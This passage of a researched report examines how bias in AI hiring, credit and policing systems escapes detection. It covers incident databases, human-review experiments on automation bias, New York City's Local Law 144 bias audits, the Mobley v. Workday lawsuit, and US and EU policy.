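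Even an official investigation may be unable to measure the harm. Inspectors who reviewed the police searches couldn't establish whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*. Poor records may be one reason. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only two forces in England and Wales had audited the required number of searches, while 22 had sent in incomplete information or none. So the lack of reported wrongful arrests is weak evidence that none occurred.

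Incident databases collect reports of harm involving AI, so they can preserve cases that a developer would prefer not to publicize. But if they depend on the same publicity, they do little to correct the selection bias. The AI Incident Database's record of the police case consists of a press report, and a second record gives the same error rates in almost the same words. Treating the two as independent evidence would count one laboratory test twice. Incident databases also contain no harmless changes, so they can't supply the missing rate.

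Bias bounties, which pay outsiders for demonstrating a bias, could uncover more of the faults that users don't notice. A reward might persuade someone to run thousands of paired loan applications, which no ordinary customer would do. But participants need access to the system, and a member of the public can't send test pictures to the police database. Participants who find nothing also have no reason to report what they tried. Some reported biases will be due to chance, as in a wide search for weak subgroups, so the developer would have to check each one on new cases.

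To estimate the risk of small changes, a developer could choose 100 of its past small changes at random and test each thoroughly, whether or not anyone had complained. If none had caused a serious fault that the tests could detect, the true rate of such faults would probably be below 3%.

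## Studies of human reviewers and official bias audits

Once a system is in use, many laws and company policies also rely on human review of its recommendations and on bias audits as safeguards. Researchers have tested human review in controlled experiments. The evidence on compulsory audits comes mostly from one New York City law.

### Choosing candidates with a biased adviser

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output when they should question it. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) recruited 528 people online in the United States to test how far this tendency carries racial bias into hiring.

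Each participant read a job description and five résumés and had four minutes to pick three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was plainly unqualified, so anyone who avoided that candidate had to pick two people from one group and one from the other. Participants did this once without help and three more times with recommendations from a simulated AI system, which was balanced in one round, moderately biased in another and severely biased in the third.

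The researchers took the size of the moderate bias from three real language models, which had preferred white candidates when ranking résumés. Some participants saw this bias reversed. In the severe version, the system recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The table compares the recommendations with people's choices for well-paid, high-status jobs and poorly paid, low-status ones.

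| Recommendations | High status: AI favours white | High status: people favour white | Low status: AI favours white | Low status: people favour white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | – | 41.4% |
| Balanced | 50% | 48.8% | 50% | 53.7% |
| Moderate bias | 73.7% | 75.0% | 76.5% | 70.4% |
| Moderate bias, reversed | 26.3% | 25.0% | 23.5% | 22.7% |
| Only white candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 100% | 84.8% |
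| Only non-white candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0% | 13.8% |

People resisted a little when the bias was severe, but when it was moderate their choices matched the system's almost exactly. Of the 16 comparisons between biased recommendations and either balanced recommendations or none, three were not statistically significant, and all three involved moderate bias.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the result, because Wilson and colleagues discarded the 345 trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. But the other four candidates were about equally good, so participants had little reason to reject the system's advice. A recruiter might be more likely to reject it if the system preferred a clearly weaker applicant. The participants also weren't professional recruiters, and nobody's job depended on their choices.

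A low opinion of the system only partly protected participants from its bias. When it recommended only non-white candidates for high-status jobs, participants who rated its advice as poor still favoured white candidates about 45 percentage points less often than without advice. Those who said the advice was unimportant hardly changed their choices when a severe bias matched common stereotypes about race and status, but changed them by about 49 percentage points when it contradicted those stereotypes. Wilson and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory. They may mean that people guard against the bias they expect but miss the opposite one.

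### Why a single case looks normal

The participants had little chance of recognizing even the severe bias from the recommendations alone. Each participant saw the severe version only once, and a fair system that picked two of four equally good candidates at random would choose both from the same group a third of the time.

Reviewing more cases makes bias easier to notice, but only slowly. Suppose 50 reviewers each handle 20 applicants from group A and 20 from group B, all equally qualified, and the system recommends 50% of group A but only 40% of group B. The average reviewer sees ten recommendations for group A and eight for group B. Chance typically shifts that gap by about three in either direction, so roughly a third of the reviewers will see at least as many recommendations for group B as for group A. Someone who combined all 2,000 records would find 500 recommendations for group A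 and 400 for group B, a gap about 4.5 standard deviations from zero.

Reviewers often lack even these small samples. A recruiter who reads only the applications that the system recommends never sees the people it wrongly rejected. Reviewers also see only one version of each application, so they can't tell whether the recommendation would have changed if the applicant had a different name.

### How people pick up a system's bias

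A reviewer may also stop being an independent check. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 participants in total, in which people's own judgements drifted towards those of a biased system.

Researchers showed 50 people arrays of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the arrays were more sad than happy, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. The researchers then trained a neural network on those 5,000 answers, and it classified 65% of new arrays as sad.

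The network increased the bias because the human answers were noisy, agreeing with the true average only 63% of the time. The researchers checked this by training the network on other labels with the same three-point lean toward "sad". Its bias stayed at three points when the labels were otherwise accurate, but it answered "sad" every time when they were otherwise random. In the random case, the pictures didn't help predict the labels, so the best strategy was to always give the more common answer, which was right 53% of the time.

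Another 50 people then worked with the network trained on human answers. They judged each array, saw the network's answer and could change their own. Before working with it, they had answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. The share of "sad" judgments they made before seeing the network's answer to each array rose from 50.7% in the first block of trials to 61.4% in the last. People who worked with human partners showed no such increase.

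In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were travelling to the right. One algorithm they worked with overestimated this by about 25 points. People's own overestimate rose from 0.6 to 2.7 points, a small increase compared with the algorithm's error. When 50 other people used only the biased algorithm for five blocks, their estimates shifted by an average of 5.0 points, and the shift grew over time. Working with an accurate algorithm reduced people's errors from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

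Participants said the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, although the measured influence was equal. Asking reviewers whether a system has affected them is therefore a poor test of its influence.

Tasks involving faces and dots are very different from reviewing loan files, but one experiment used a commercial type of product, the image generator Stable Diffusion. When asked for photographs of a financial manager, it produced white men 85% of the time. People who had seen such pictures became more likely to pick a white man as the probable financial manager from a set of six faces, while people who had seen abstract patterns did not.

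This drift could also mislead an auditor who treats reviewers' decisions as the correct answers. If the reviewers have learned the system's bias, their decisions will match the system's, and the match will look like evidence that the system is accurate.

### Training, labels and displays

Some participants in the hiring experiment took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. This timed sorting task measures how readily people connect groups with ideas, in this case race with high or low status. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems’ hiring biases, study finds* (2025), adding such tests to recruiters' training may reduce bias.

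The evidence for this is weak. People who took the test first chose Black or Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs about 13 percentage points more often than people who took it afterwards. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was. Wilson and colleagues also report no significant sign that the test changed how closely people followed the recommendations. The test may have shifted choices towards candidates who defied stereotypes, whatever the system advised. That would counter a system biased towards stereotypical choices but reinforce one biased the other way. A test about race may also have revealed the purpose of the experiment to participants.

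Other attempts have had partial success. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 hiring experiment in which people relied less on recommendations once they noticed the bias. Pointing out a known bias might therefore help, but that isn't possible for a bias nobody has found. They also cite evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance mainly when tasks are difficult, and that the effect depends on the type of explanation. An explanation that leaves out the real cause, as many chains of thought do, could make a biased recommendation more convincing.

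Glickman and Sharot varied only whether people were told that a network's advice came from a machine or a person. When the network disagreed with them, people changed their answer 33% of the time if they knew it was a machine and 17% of the time if they believed it was a person. Employers can't honestly tell reviewers that software is a person, but they could avoid presenting it as an authority. Another common proposal is to ask reviewers to decide before they see the recommendation. This prevents simple copying on that case, but Glickman and Sharot's participants answered first and still became more biased over time.

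### What New York City requires

Audits can look for patterns that individual reviewers miss. New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* was among the first laws to require them, and the city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated employment decision tool must have an independent auditor examine it for bias within the year before use, publish a summary of the results, and tell candidates in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

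The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, but not by age or disability. The law doesn't set a minimum ratio or require the employer to act on a bad result, though other laws against discrimination still apply. So the audit has no pass or fail result, but a reader who knows the four-fifths rule will probably take any ratio above 0.8 as a pass.

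A tool falls under the law only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. Under the city's narrow definition, this happens only when the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer who treats the score as one factor among several can therefore decide that the law doesn't apply, and cite human review as a reason to skip the audit. In the hiring experiment, however, people mostly followed the recommendations even though they were free to ignore them.

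The rules also let an auditor combine data from several employers who use the same tool. An employer may rely on the combined audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Suppose ten employers each have 1,000 applicants from each of two groups. Nine select 50% of each group, and the tenth selects 50% of one and 20% of the other. The combined rates are 50% and 47%, a ratio of 0.94. All ten employers can publish that ratio, even though the tenth employer's own ratio is 0.4. Pooling across employers and positions similarly hid problems in the pymetrics data that Bommasani and colleagues analysed.

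Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* says the law is meant to make employers account for how their systems treat the actual population of job seekers. An average over other companies' applicants serves that purpose badly.

### Who publishes an audit

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators check 391 employers. They found bias audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers hadn't necessarily broken the law, because some may not have used an automated hiring tool and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law's definition. Outsiders can't tell these cases from violations, which is what the title refers to.

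The city's own inspectors had the same difficulty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces the law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible cases among the same companies.

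According to the Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department struggled most when employers disclosed neither their use of AI nor an audit. The department therefore relied on employers to make the disclosures it was supposed to enforce. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

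Employers also have a reason not to publish their audits. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of use can count as a separate violation, but a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive lawsuit. Published audits are therefore likely to look better than unpublished ones.

### A lawsuit without the necessary data

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, shows how hard it is to prove bias when the records are poor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023 after companies that used its systems had rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In Financial Express' *‘Job application rejected at 1:30 AM’*, he recalls that one rejection arrived at about 1:30 a.m. on a weekend, which made him suspect a machine. The timing suggests automation, but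 a simple, unbiased filter for minimum requirements could have sent the same email.

Judge Rita Lin ruled in July 2024 that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers. In May 2025 she allowed people with age claims to join, and more than 15,000 did. Black Enterprise's *Workday Loses Bid To Dismiss AI Hiring Bias Lawsuit* (2026) reports that on 22 June 2026 she let most of an expanded complaint proceed, including the claim that gaps in employment act as a proxy for disability. None of these rulings decides whether the software is biased.

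In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes of applicants so that it could decide their claims together. They argue that Workday applies common screening logic across its customers, according to the law firm Duane Morris' podcast *The Class Action Weekly Wire*. Workday opposed the request on 10 November and also asked Lin to break up the age group. According to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), Workday says that its customers configure the tools differently and make their own decisions, and that it tests its products for bias. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

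Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes Workday's filings. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had to hand over do not include it. If so, nobody can calculate an impact ratio for the group with the most plaintiffs. A New York audit wouldn't have supplied one either, since it doesn't cover age.

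Workday also points out that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not, so a rejection alone isn't evidence of AI screening. The comparison is weak evidence about whether the features are biased, because only people with bad outcomes had a reason to join the case.

If the company's main argument is right and each employer's settings make the tool behave differently, an audit that averages over employers reveals little about any one of them. Pooling is more defensible if the tool behaves much the same everywhere, but that would also strengthen the case for a class action.

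Other cases may end without the court examining a system. *Hiring Bias Rulings Show Employer Risks Beyond AI* (Haldar and Lawrence-Hardy, 2026) describes two recent decisions that show how an employer can defeat a claim without the court deciding whether the employer used AI.

### US policy and the EU's delayed duties

Mobley's case relies on disparate impact, the legal principle that a practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended harm. In Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. A lawyer on the Duane Morris podcast loosely describes the order as outlawing disparate impact claims by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency for job discrimination. But an executive order can't repeal a statute, and federal employment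 law still lets private plaintiffs bring these claims, as the plaintiffs in Mobley's case do.

The order matters for hidden bias because a neural network has no intent for a plaintiff to prove. Federal agencies are less willing to investigate, which leaves more of that work to states, cities, and the applicants themselves, who often don't know that software screened them.

The EU's AI Act is broader and classes systems that filter job applications or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias, keep technical records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. The organizations that use them will have to assign competent people to that oversight and keep logs. For most such systems, the developer will assess its own compliance. The EU has postponed these duties until December 2027, so there is no evidence yet of how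 well they work.

Under the Act, overseers are expected to remain aware of automation bias, but the experiments give little reason to think awareness is enough. The researchers who ran the hiring experiment argue in Brookings' *AI’s threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short, because people can't adequately identify the biases that enter their decisions.

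### What an audit is worth

The best argument for compulsory audits is that they make employers collect the data. An employer that must report selection rates by race has to record applicants' race, or at least how many didn't state it, and know which applicants the tool scored. Mobley's case has stalled over facts of this kind. An employer that has seen a selection-rate ratio of 0.6 also can't later claim ignorance, even if the law doesn't require it to change anything.

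Critics object that a good impact ratio gives false assurance, and the design of New York's audit supports their objection. A tool that selected applicants by tossing a coin would have a ratio near 1.0, so a good ratio doesn't show that a tool makes sensible decisions or would repeat them given the same applicants. It also doesn't show whether equally qualified people were treated equally. A company that publishes a ratio of 0.94 may still reject people because of their dialect, their age or an extra space in a résumé.

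The records could still be useful where the headline number is misleading, because researchers can break them down by position, as Bommasani and colleagues did. But New York requires employers to publish a summary, and a summary of pooled data can't be broken down this way.

New York's audit also measures what the tool recommends, but an applicant's outcome may depend on how a recruiter uses the recommendation. An employer could measure the recommendation's influence on recruiters by hiding it in a random share of cases and comparing their choices, much as Wilson and colleagues compared rounds with and without advice. The comparison would probably understate the effect if the recruiters had used the tool for months, because they might have learned which applicants it tends to recommend and would favor similar ones even when the recommendation was hidden.
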